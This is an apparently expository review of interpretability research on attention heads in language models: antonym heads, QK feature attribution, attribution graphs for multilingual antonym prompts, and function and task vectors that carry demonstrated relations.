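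QK attribution requires a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, propose a method that needs only examples. The researcher picks a property and collects query–key pairs in which it matches and others in which it does not, with everything else as similar as possible. The method then subtracts one average from the other:

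ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Here q kᵀ is a table that multiplies every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key. If a property has the value +1 or −1 in both, the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so the difference between matching and non-matching pairs is 2. A property unrelated to the match has the same average product in both sets and cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, that account for the difference. The property's rank is the number of direction pairs needed to account for 99% of the difference's squared size.

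The researchers first trained single attention heads on an artificial task where they knew the right answer. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties it had to match. With too few dimensions, the head encoded the two properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

They then applied the method to two language models, and the main results come from Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. One test looked at filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. A single pair of directions was enough for each of five categories. In the resulting five-dimensional space, the queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. Swapping the coordinates of, say, a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other, much more than swapping coordinates in a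 random space of the same size. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

A second test separated position from identity and found that the same head can match by both. The prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find that box by order, matching the second object to the second box, for example, or by the word "jam" itself. Matching by order usually took up two or three dimensions, and matching by word took up nine or ten. Swapping the coordinates in either set of dimensions moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps had a negligible effect.

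These interventions measured attention, not the model's answers. The method also finds only properties that the researcher has thought to look for. In the artificial task, heads with enough dimensions split a property into smaller independent parts, so a property that seems natural to a person may not be the unit the model uses. Lee and colleagues leave a version that needs no labelled examples to future work.

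### What the same heads do in ordinary text

Researchers have named most of these heads for what they do on a narrow set of prompts. Luger and colleagues warn that this rarely matches what a head does across all kinds of text. Two heads that Anthropic had studied before are examples of this mismatch.

One early-layer head is known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from a line break to the previous one. In other text, the same head attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. A head can combine unrelated behaviours more easily than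 an MLP neuron can, because it can write each result along a different direction, while a neuron always writes along the same one.

Even a behaviour that looks simple may have unexpected limits. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The feature pairs for years had suggested that it would respond to the whole range, and the attention patterns hadn't shown the cutoff either.

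The other head helps to answer multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The head attended to the right option by pairing a "correct answer" feature there with a feature for being about to answer, and then copied the option's letter. Its strongest examples in ordinary text include dialogues between two speakers and texts that the model has to classify as positive or negative, but no multiple-choice questions. In all these examples, the head seems to attend to and copy content that the model has marked as relevant and about to recur.

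In this case the plots showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. Features for different sorts of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together, which suggests a single general behaviour. Luger and colleagues lean towards that view but are not convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and do not have a description of the head precise enough to test on the rest.

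## Heads that turn a word into its opposite

An antonym head is an attention head whose OV circuit maps a word towards its opposite. When it attends to "hot", it raises the logit for "cold", whether or not "cold" occurs in the prompt. An induction head can't do this, because it copies what it attends to. In "hot: cold, up: down, big:", an antonym head that attends from the last colon to "big" could supply the missing "small".

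Fuzzy induction across antonyms only requires a model to detect that two words are opposites, which is different from producing a word's opposite. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used probes and activation patching to find where Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B encode antonymy and three other relations. A model could encode the relation between two words and still lack a component that computes one from the other.

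### Running a word list through every head

The main evidence for antonym heads in open models comes from *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The post takes its approach from work on successor heads, which turn "3" into "4". It uses 54 pairs of opposites, such as true–false and tall–short, compiled with the help of a language model. Each word is a single token in every model studied.

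The test ignores attention and calculates what a head would write if it attended to a given word w:

logits = W_U W_OV x_w + b

Here x_w is the vector for the word after the model's first layer, W_U is the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and b is a bias. The author used the vector after the first layer because that layer seems to complete the embedding. In trials, the test worked only with both that layer's attention heads and its MLP.

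For each head, this gives a table with 108 rows for the input words and 108 columns for the output words. The head's score is the share of rows in which the highest logit belongs to the opposite of the input. A head that ranked the words at random would score about 1%.

The best head in Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, is head 1 in layer 9. It scored a little over 60%, or about 65 of the 108 words. Some of its errors come from the list. For example, the head turns "loud" into "soft", which is a reasonable answer, but the list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard".

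The author ran the test on 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters and judged by eye that all but the two smallest Pythia models had antonym heads. Larger models tended to have higher-scoring heads, but the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models scored lower than the next size down. The author thinks these models probably combine several heads to compute an opposite, which a test of one head at a time would miss.

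### Category heads

The word list also turned up heads that promote related words in general. The author calls them category induction heads, although the test does not require them to match anything earlier in the text. One in Pythia-1b maps "north" to "north", "south", "east" and "west". With invented numbers, this is how several kinds of head might change three logits after attending to "hot":

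| Kind of head | "hot" | "cold" | "big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Category | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Antonym | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Antonym, with suppression of the input | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia-2.8b belongs in the last row because it promotes the opposite of the word it attends to and lowers that word's own logit.

Category heads make the score harder to interpret. For most inputs, the list contains only two words from the same category, the input and its opposite. If a head promotes both about equally, small differences will put the opposite first roughly half the time, and the head will score near 50% without computing opposites. In the two smallest Pythia models, the top-scoring heads looked like category heads. For the head in Pythia-1b, the full table is therefore better evidence than its 60% score, because the table shows high values for the opposites and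 no matching line of high values for the input words.

A QK circuit can make a similar distinction between a word and related words. *The self hating attention head* describes a head in GPT-2 that should attend from "purple" to "blue", but not to "cat" or to "purple" itself. Among all the heads in the model, it was an outlier in how much of its attention went to other words in the same category. Some antonym heads also pick out other members of a category, but in this head the selection determines where it attends.

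### Eigenvalues near −1

The author of the LessWrong post also looked for the mechanism in the OV matrices. An eigenvector of W_OV is a direction v that the head only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue:

W_OV v = λ v

The head multiplies a vector along this direction by λ, which preserves the vector's direction if λ is positive and reverses it if λ is negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the head also rotates vectors within a plane. Elhage and colleagues had treated mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. In the top-scoring heads of nearly all 13 models, the largest eigenvalues instead had a negative real part and almost no imaginary part. In Pythia-1b, they were close to −1.

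This fits how some people define antonyms, as word pairs that share every relevant property except one (Luisto, 2026, *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*). Suppose the vector for "hot" contains one unit of a temperature direction and one unit of a direction for the high end of a scale. A head with eigenvalues of 0.8 for the first and −1 for the second would write 0.8 units of temperature and −1 unit of "high end", which is close to "cold". The same head would turn "cold" back into "hot". Luisto proposes that antonym heads work in roughly this way, and that some of the remaining eigenvalues carry the category the two words share, such as points of the compass for "north" and "south".

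However, negative eigenvalues alone do not identify an antonym head, because a head that merely suppresses the word it attends to also writes the reverse of what it reads. In the notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a copying head has large positive values where a word's row meets its own column, and a suppression head has negative values there. In the LessWrong post, the eigenvalue pattern set the antonym heads apart from a random sample of heads and from the category head in Pythia-1b, but that comparison doesn't rule out the same pattern in suppression heads. Only the word table shows that a head promotes "cold" as well as reversing part of "hot".

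The author then tried to test the idea directly by isolating and manipulating the reversed directions, but the results were inconclusive. One explanation in the post is that antonym heads also seem to translate between the directions a word occupies near the start of the network and the different directions that the final matrix converts into that word. An eigenvector comes from comparing a head's input with its output as if both used the same directions, so isolating single eigenvectors did not capture this translation. The author did notice that these eigenvectors were reversed between a word and its antonym more often than randomly chosen ones from the same head, but did not study this rigorously.

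In a QK circuit, a negative eigenvalue raises the attention score when the query and the key contain the same direction with opposite signs. Kamath and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in concordance heads, which attend when a statement fits, and mostly negative in discordance heads, which attend when it does not. An antonym head needs the negative eigenvalue in W_OV instead, where it changes the word the head promotes.

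### Removing one head at a time

A head can score well on the word list and still contribute nothing to the model's answers, because it may never attend to those words. The author therefore wrote out the pairs one per line, such as "true false" and "hot cold", and measured the model's loss on only the second word of each pair, since the first is arbitrary. Loss is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The author then replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and recorded how much the loss rose.

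The experiment covered the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. Removing the top-scoring head generally had a very large effect, and in two of the models it did more damage than removing any other head. This is the post's best evidence that models use these heads, because the author had selected them from the weights before looking at their effect on any text.

In the other two models, removing some other head did more damage, and the author did not investigate what those heads do. They may compute opposites together with the antonym head. They may also be needed to recognise the pattern, since the model has to infer from the earlier lines that it should give opposites. Removing either kind of head would raise the loss, so the experiment can't distinguish a head that produces the opposite from one that detects that the task calls for an opposite. The model also has to predict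 "short" immediately after "tall", so the head must attend to the position it is writing to, whereas after "big:" it would have to attend back from the colon to "big".

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an analysis that gave a reason to expect antonym heads in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it completes three prompts with the same meaning, in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which the model completes with "grand".

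"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used attribution graphs to study how a model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The nodes in these graphs are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. The three graphs had the same general structure. Features for "small" were active at the word "small", "petit" or "小", and features for opposites were active at the end of the prompt. Together these activated features for "large". Separate features tracked the language, such as a feature for an opening quotation mark in French text, and determined which word for "large" the model produced.

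The graphs shared a structure and many features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

The researchers tested the division into three parts by replacing one part at a time:

| Part | Location | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | end of the prompt, middle layers | "antonym" features with "synonym" features | a synonym of "small" in the same language |
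| Operand | the word "small", early layers | size features with heat features | the opposite of "hot" in the same language |
| Language | end of the prompt, first few layers | one language's features with another's | "large" in the new language |

The "synonym" and heat features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the model represents the operation and the operand independently of the language. However, replacing the operation required unnaturally strong activation. The "synonym" features were set to six times their strength in the original prompt, and the answer changed at about four times. The features in the graph may therefore be only some of those that lead the model to produce an opposite.

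The "synonym" features are also not simply the "antonym" features with the sign reversed. The vectors that detect the two groups all had positive dot products with each other. The lowest dot product among the vectors that the two groups write was only slightly negative.

English was still in some sense the default output, because the multilingual "large" features often affected the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than their counterparts in other languages. A later study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), suggests that shared circuits do not depend on English having this role. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of languages, and the models used consistent internal circuits for equivalent questions even when the training data contained no English or had no dominant language. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers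 could change the output language by intervening on a small set of language features, in this case in the final layers.

The March graphs contained edges from "small" to "large", but they left out the central step because they treated every attention weight as fixed. The "antonym" features mattered mainly because they changed where heads attended, which a graph with fixed attention can't show. The Anthropic researchers called this a kind of counterexample to their method. They could hypothesise that "opposite heads" inverted the meaning of their input, but they could not confirm it or explain why such heads would become active in this prompt.

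### What makes the heads attend to "petit"

Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt in July 2025. They first calculated which heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The contribution of one head to such an edge, which they call its head loading, is

loading = a_small · a_large · (v_largeᵀ W_OV v_small) · attention weight

where a_small and a_large are the activations of the two features and v_small and v_large are their directions. A limited set of heads accounted for these edges.

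The formula connects this result to the word list. Activations and attention weights are never negative here, so a head with a positive loading must have a positive middle term. Its OV circuit therefore turns some of "small" into "large", as an antonym head's should. But a category head could also have a positive loading, because it would promote "large" along with "small". To tell the two apart, one would have to compare the middle term with v_smallᵀ W_OV v_small, which measures how much of "small" the head passes on unchanged and should be low or negative for an antonym head.

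To explain why these heads attended to "petit", Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into pairs of features. They found two kinds of interaction, which they interpreted as at least two mechanisms working together. When they suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, at the end of the prompt, the probability of "grand" dropped sharply, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and words close to it in meaning, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing features for "adjective" on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

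With "opposite" suppressed, the model kept the topic and the language and lost only the inversion. General damage to the model would probably have produced unrelated words or lower confidence. In the March experiment, the researchers got a synonym by inserting "synonym" features. Here they inserted nothing, so the model seems to produce words like "petit" by default when the heads no longer respond to the request for an opposite. Some other route must carry the meaning of "petit" to the end of the prompt without inverting it.

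The smaller effect on the key side fits a search for a suitable word to invert. "Petit" can presumably also attract attention because it is in quotation marks and is the word the sentence is about.

### A head's abilities and its use in a prompt

The word list and the "petit" experiment have nearly opposite weaknesses. The word list covers 108 words in 13 models and doesn't depend on any one sentence, but it shows only what a head would write if it attended to a word, and it leaves out everything later layers do with the head's output. The ablation partly makes up for this in four of the models, all with at most 3 billion parameters.

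The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what causes a particular answer in a model that people actually used. But it tested only one prompt about one adjective, and Kamath and colleagues chose the heads for their role in that prompt. The heads may treat "hot" or "true" differently, and they may do unrelated work in other texts, as Luger and colleagues found for other heads in the same model. In the March experiment, the model gave the opposite of "hot" after researchers replaced the operand, but that experiment did not identify the heads involved.

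I am more confident that "opposite" features control the attention of these heads than that the heads flip a few directions and leave the rest unchanged.

An intervention supports the first, but the direct test of the second was inconclusive. Running a list of opposites through the OV circuits of the heads that Kamath and colleagues found would connect the two lines of work, though that experiment is missing.

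The French prompt also makes the task easier by including the word "contraire", from which the model can derive its "opposite" features. The prompt "hot: cold, up: down, big:" has no such word, so the example pairs have to supply that signal if an antonym head is to attend to "big". The Anthropic researchers noted in March 2025 that their "antonym" and "synonym" features can be understood as function vectors, which other researchers had extracted from prompts made up of such pairs.

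## Function vectors, which hold a demonstrated relation

A function vector is the sum of a few attention heads' average outputs on prompts that give examples of one task. If researchers build one from antonym prompts and add it to the model's residual stream as it processes a prompt with no examples, the model often answers with an opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) introduced the term and a method for finding the heads.

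The vector is the same whatever word the model has to respond to, so it can't contain the answer. Adding it to a prompt about "big" leads the model to answer "small", and to one about "fast", "slow". The vector specifies an operation, which other parts of the model carry out on the word in the prompt.

### From an average state to single heads

Todd and colleagues began with a simple test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They ran the model on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. Then they added this average to the stream at the same layer in prompts that contained one word and no examples. GPT-J gave the opposite of the word in 24.3% of cases.

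The average state therefore carried some information about the task, but also everything else that accumulates at the end of a prompt. To isolate the task information, the researchers searched the attention heads, because these are the components that move information from the examples to the last position. They did not search the MLPs.

Each prompt in the main experiments contained ten pairs of words and then an eleventh word, the query, without its answer. A "Q" and a colon introduced each input, and an "A" and a colon introduced each output, so the model had to answer after a colon. For each task, the researchers ran the model on 100 prompts of this kind and averaged each head's output at the last token:

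ā_h = (1/n) Σ a_h(p), summed over the n prompts p

where a_h(p) is the output of head h on prompt p. They used only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first. The pairs and the query change from one prompt to the next, so the contributions of particular words tend to cancel out. What remains is whatever the prompts have in common, which includes the task but also the layout.

To make similar prompts without the task, the researchers then paired each input with a random output, as in "hot: thin, up: cold, fat: down, big:". The layout and the kinds of words are the same, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relation.

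### The causal effect of one head

To test a head, the researchers ran the model on a scrambled prompt and replaced that head's output at the last token with its average from the correct prompts. This is activation patching, except that the replacement is an average and not the output from a single run. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

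CIE(h, p̃) = P(answer | p̃, with ā_h in place of h's own output) − P(answer | p̃)

where p̃ is the scrambled prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after the scrambled prompt above. With the head's average patched in, the probability rises to 0.16, so the CIE is 0.06. On another scrambled prompt, the patch raises the probability of the right antonym from 0.20 to 0.22, an effect of 0.02. Over these two prompts, the head's mean effect on antonyms is 0.04.

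The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean across tasks as well as prompts:

AIE(h) = average over tasks of [average over scrambled prompts of CIE(h, p̃)]

Averaging over tasks affects which heads rank highest. Here are invented mean effects for two heads:

| Task | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Capitals | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Plurals | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AIE | 0.04 | 0.03 |

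Head B contributes more to the antonym task, but head A ranks higher because it helps with every task. The method therefore favours heads that help with many tasks. In GPT-J this probably made little difference, because the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across tasks.

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on 25 scrambled prompts for each of 18 tasks. The highest AIE of any head was about 0.053, so patching in that head raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average. The highest AIE in Llama 2 70B was lower, about 0.037, though that model has more than eleven times as many heads.

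The researchers kept the ten heads with the highest AIE out of GPT-J's 448. With more than ten, accuracy levelled off for most tasks, though a few tasks continued to improve. They used 20 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, which is about 2% of the heads in each case. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the selected heads' averages on that task:

v_t = Σ ā_h, summed over the selected heads

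Each model has one set of selected heads, so the antonym vector and the vector for capitals come from the same heads run on different prompts.

An antonym head promotes the opposite of the word it attends to, so its output depends on that word. For function-vector heads, Todd and colleagues average each head's output across different words to isolate what it writes for the task as a whole. A single head could meet both definitions.

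The selected heads also partly overlap with induction heads. They attend mostly to the outputs of the example pairs, much as an induction head attends to the token after an earlier match. But only three of the ten had high prefix matching scores on repeated random tokens (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31).

### Adding the vector to a prompt

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model:

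x′ = x + v_t

where x is the stream after layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 15 in GPT-NeoX, or layer 26 in Llama 2 70B. The vector loses almost all its effect when they add it in late layers. Unlike the patch used to find the heads, this intervention doesn't replace anything, and the heads still write their usual outputs in the new prompt.

GPT-J's selected heads range from layer 8 to layer 24, so adding all their average outputs at layer 9 introduces most of them earlier than in a normal run. Todd and colleagues checked whether this mattered by adding each head's average output at its own layer instead. The two methods performed about equally well on most tasks. With no examples in the prompt, adding the averages at their own layers worked worse for French translation and better for past tenses.

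The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the query, and "scrambled" prompts contain ten pairs with random outputs.

| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | Scrambled | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
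| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores rather than accuracy on all queries. If a model answers 80% of all queries correctly from ten examples and the vector recovers 57.5% of those, that amounts to 46% of all queries. Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J without this filter and found similar results, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks.

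The scrambled prompts are an easier test, since GPT-J got 39.1% right on them even without the vector. A list of countries randomly paired with capitals still shows the model that it should answer with a capital, in a single word. A zero-shot prompt gives neither clue, so it is a stricter test of whether the vector encodes the task.

Zero-shot accuracy also varied widely between tasks. In the paper's results for GPT-J, which averaged slightly lower at about 52%, accuracy with the vector ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capitals, and was 48.2% for antonyms. On 34 further tasks, the average zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The vector had little effect on some tasks that GPT-J could do from examples, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews.

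### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's vectors, extracted from prompts with one layout, also worked with 20 others. These layouts used arrows or labels such as "input" and "output" in place of "Q" and "A". Adding the vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, and accuracy on scrambled prompts from 32.3% to 76.2%. The zero-shot results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points.

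The researchers also inserted query words into ordinary English sentences and let GPT-J continue them. They added the antonym vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Start of the sentence | GPT-J alone | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
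| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "x" … it turns out that it means | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

None of these sentences calls for an opposite. Most call for a definition, and the last explicitly calls for a synonym. With the vector, GPT-J nevertheless wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal" and that "limitless" means "finite", so the vector can override the relation a sentence calls for.

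These percentages are not directly comparable with the zero-shot results, because the model has five tokens to produce the antonym and receives the vector more than once. The wording also affects some tasks more than others. After "When I think of x, I usually", the past-tense vector produced the right word in 16.1% of cases and the French vector in 19.0%, although both did much better in the other sentences.

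Function vectors can carry more than the relation the examples were meant to demonstrate. The English-to-French examples were pairs of single words, but GPT-J with that vector sometimes translated a word and then continued in French. After explaining that "knight" means "chevalier", it went on with "Je lis un livre". The vector seems to trigger writing in French as well as translating a word. It was added at each new token, which could have encouraged this.

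### A sufficient cause, but perhaps not the only one

These experiments show that a function vector is sufficient to trigger a task in many prompts, but not that a model needs the vector when the prompt contains examples. Later heads could also attend to the example pairs and infer the relation directly. A zero-shot test can't detect this because its prompt contains no pairs. To find out whether the model depends on the heads that produce the function vector, researchers have to ablate them and measure how its performance changes.

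The selection procedure can also miss relevant heads. It patches one head at a time from correct prompts into scrambled ones, so heads that have an effect only in combination can each get a CIE of zero. The ten highest-ranked heads work as a set, but other sets may work too.

The accuracy that the vector fails to restore also matters. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it brings accuracy close to the level reached with examples and above the zero-shot level. In the experiments by Todd and colleagues, accuracy with ten examples is 100% because of the filter. With the vector, Llama 2 70B comes fairly close, at 83.8%. GPT-J reaches 57.5%, which is clearly above its zero-shot score, but it fails on more than two-fifths of the queries it could answer from examples. The vector may lack some of the information, or the sum may not work equally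 well for every task at a single layer.

### Task vectors, which replace the whole state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same phenomenon in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They copied the entire residual stream at one position instead of adding up the outputs of selected heads. Todd and colleagues note on their project page that the two preprints appeared on the same day.

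Hendel and colleagues used prompts with arrows, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". To get a vector that depended on the examples but not on "Corn", they first replaced "Corn" with an unrelated query, "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow after some layer L. This saved state is the task vector. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one. The layers after L could still attend to "Corn", but the prompt no longer contained any examples.

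The researchers chose L for each model using separate development data, and the best layer was always an intermediate one. They tested 18 tasks on seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on antonyms was 19% with the query alone, 74% with the task vector and 80% with the examples.

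To check whether the unrelated query influenced the vector, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and unrelated queries. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, so neither the examples nor the query had much influence.

The researchers also tested whether the model would go back to following examples if the prompt contained them. They gave it examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. In one case, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, and the vector was for "-ing" forms.

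With that vector in place, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. The effect was weaker for two other pairs of tasks. When the examples demonstrated finding the next letter of the alphabet, a vector for capital letters overrode them in 77% of cases, and when they demonstrated picking the last item of a list, a vector for the first item overrode them in 78%.

In these tasks, then, the later layers relied mainly on the state at the last position, even when the prompt contained contrary examples. This is some evidence against a strong second route from the examples to the answer after layer L. But it concerns the whole state at that position rather than the output of ten heads, and every earlier head and MLP may have contributed to that state.

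The two groups' percentages should not be compared directly. Hendel and colleagues did not restrict their tests to queries that the model could already answer, and an arrow alone is a helpful prompt for antonyms. Across the LLaMA and Pythia models, a bare word and arrow produced the antonym in 19% to 37% of cases. The methods also differ in what they transfer and how:

| Vector | What it contains | What researchers do with it |
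|---|---|---|
| Task vector | the whole state at one position, from a single prompt | replace the state in the new prompt |
| Layer average | the whole state, averaged over many prompts | add it to the state in the new prompt |
| Function vector | the outputs of selected heads, averaged over many prompts | add it to the state in the new prompt |

Todd and colleagues compared the layer average with the function vector in GPT-J. Across the six tasks, the layer average raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%, while the function vector raised it to 57.5%. On scrambled prompts, accuracy was 79.5% with the layer average and 90.8% with the function vector. The layer average did better in the first test, at 24.3%, but that test covered only antonyms and used layer 12.

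Replacing one whole state with another works well, but adding them works badly, perhaps because the two states have a lot in common, such as information about the token at that position, and addition doubles it. Neither group tested this explanation.

Earlier researchers used the term "task vector" for a direction in a model's weights, which they obtained by training the model on a task. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term for a vector of activations that the model computes while it reads a prompt.

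They used simple tasks with single-token answers and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism as poorly understood.

### Choosing heads without patching

Finding function-vector heads by patching takes a separate run of the model for each head on each scrambled prompt. GPT-J has 448 heads, so testing them all on 25 scrambled prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 patched runs.

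*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, September 2026) proposed a method that needs less computation. It compares a head's output on task prompts with its expected output in ordinary text. If a head's output at the final colon of an antonym prompt is very different from its output at an average colon, the head is probably responding to something specific to that prompt.

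The expected output is the "mean field". From about 2 million tokens of web text, the researchers estimate how much attention a head pays on average from one token to another, and what it writes when it attends to a typical occurrence of that token. For a prompt that ends in a colon, the expected output is

ẑ_h = Σ P_h(colon, u) · v_h(u), summed over the tokens u in the vocabulary

where P_h(colon, u) is the average attention from a colon to token u, and v_h(u) is what the head writes for a typical u. In GPT-J they used a simpler estimate, the head's average output at colons in the text. The head's deviation on a task is

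r_h = (average output at the final colon of the task prompts) − ẑ_h

They rank the heads by the length of r_h and add up the deviations of the top ten. After a single pass through the web text, this method needs only one run per task prompt and no scrambled prompts.

Subtracting each head's expected output can change both the ranking of the heads and the vector. Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that head A writes (5, 0) at an ordinary colon and (5, 1) at the end of antonym prompts, while head B writes (0, 0) and (0, 3). Head A has the longer output on antonym prompts, but its deviation is only (0, 1) and head B's is (0, 3), so head B ranks higher. The sum of the raw outputs would also include the (5, 0) that head A writes at every colon, which has nothing to do with antonyms.

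Adler and colleagues compared their method with patching in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and 208 heads. For each of six tasks, they extracted vectors from 20 word pairs and tested them in zero-shot prompts on 40 others. They repeated this with three different splits. They built vectors from raw outputs and from deviations, and tried each with both ways of choosing heads. The table gives the share of correct answers.

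| Task | Patching, raw outputs | Patching, deviations | Mean field, raw outputs | Mean field, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tenses | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Languages of countries | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currencies | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

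The first column of results follows the recipe of Todd and colleagues, and the last is the full mean-field method. Adler and colleagues describe their head selection as comparable in accuracy to patching, and the two complete methods do have similar averages across the six tasks, 0.38 and 0.39. But the mean-field method does much better on past tenses and fails completely on capitals and currencies, so it can't simply replace patching in this model.

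Choosing heads by patching and adding up their deviations gave the best average accuracy, 0.58. For these heads, subtracting the expected output helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth. It did not help the heads chosen by the mean-field method, and slightly lowered their accuracy on four tasks. For antonyms, the three highest results are too close to rank with only 120 test queries.

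In Gemma, the two methods selected mostly different heads, with only two or three of the ten in common. Patching selected heads in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field method selected heads mostly in layers 6 to 9. For antonyms, the two sets shared two heads, yet both produced vectors that triggered the task. This is direct evidence that a function vector built from one set of heads need not be the only carrier of a relation. The comparison doesn't show whether the earlier heads pass the relation to the later ones or the two groups carry it separately.

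The methods agreed better in GPT-J, where the mean-field method chose four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had found, and the resulting vectors performed equally well. Adler and colleagues repeated the patching procedure on GPT-J for three separate tasks and recovered seven or eight of the original ten heads each time, so the original ranking holds up well even though it averaged over many tasks.

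In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, neither kind of vector made the model give the right answer to a zero-shot query. With the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the capital of the country in the prompt. With the raw outputs, it named no capitals at all. The deviation vector conveyed the category of the answer but didn't trigger the relation, so the model would have scored 100% on a test that only checked whether it named a capital.

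## How the example pairs are read and pooled

At the last colon of "hot: cold, up: down, big:", function-vector heads attend mostly to the example answers, "cold" and "down". Neither word means "opposite", so if the heads get the relation from these positions, earlier layers must already have written it there. Todd and colleagues' results with scrambled prompts fit this explanation. A prompt such as "hot: thin, up: cold" has the same sort of answers for the heads to attend to, but GPT-J answered far fewer queries correctly after scrambled prompts than after correctly paired ones.

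### Cutting the links between positions

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information gets from the example pairs to the last position in Gemma-2 2B. They used five tasks, which did not include antonyms: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

The researchers treated the prompt as a network of links, where a link from "hot" to "cold" means that heads at "cold" can read from "hot". To cut this link, they replaced the keys and values that "cold" reads from "hot" with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. They did this in every head and layer at once, without changing what other positions read from "hot".

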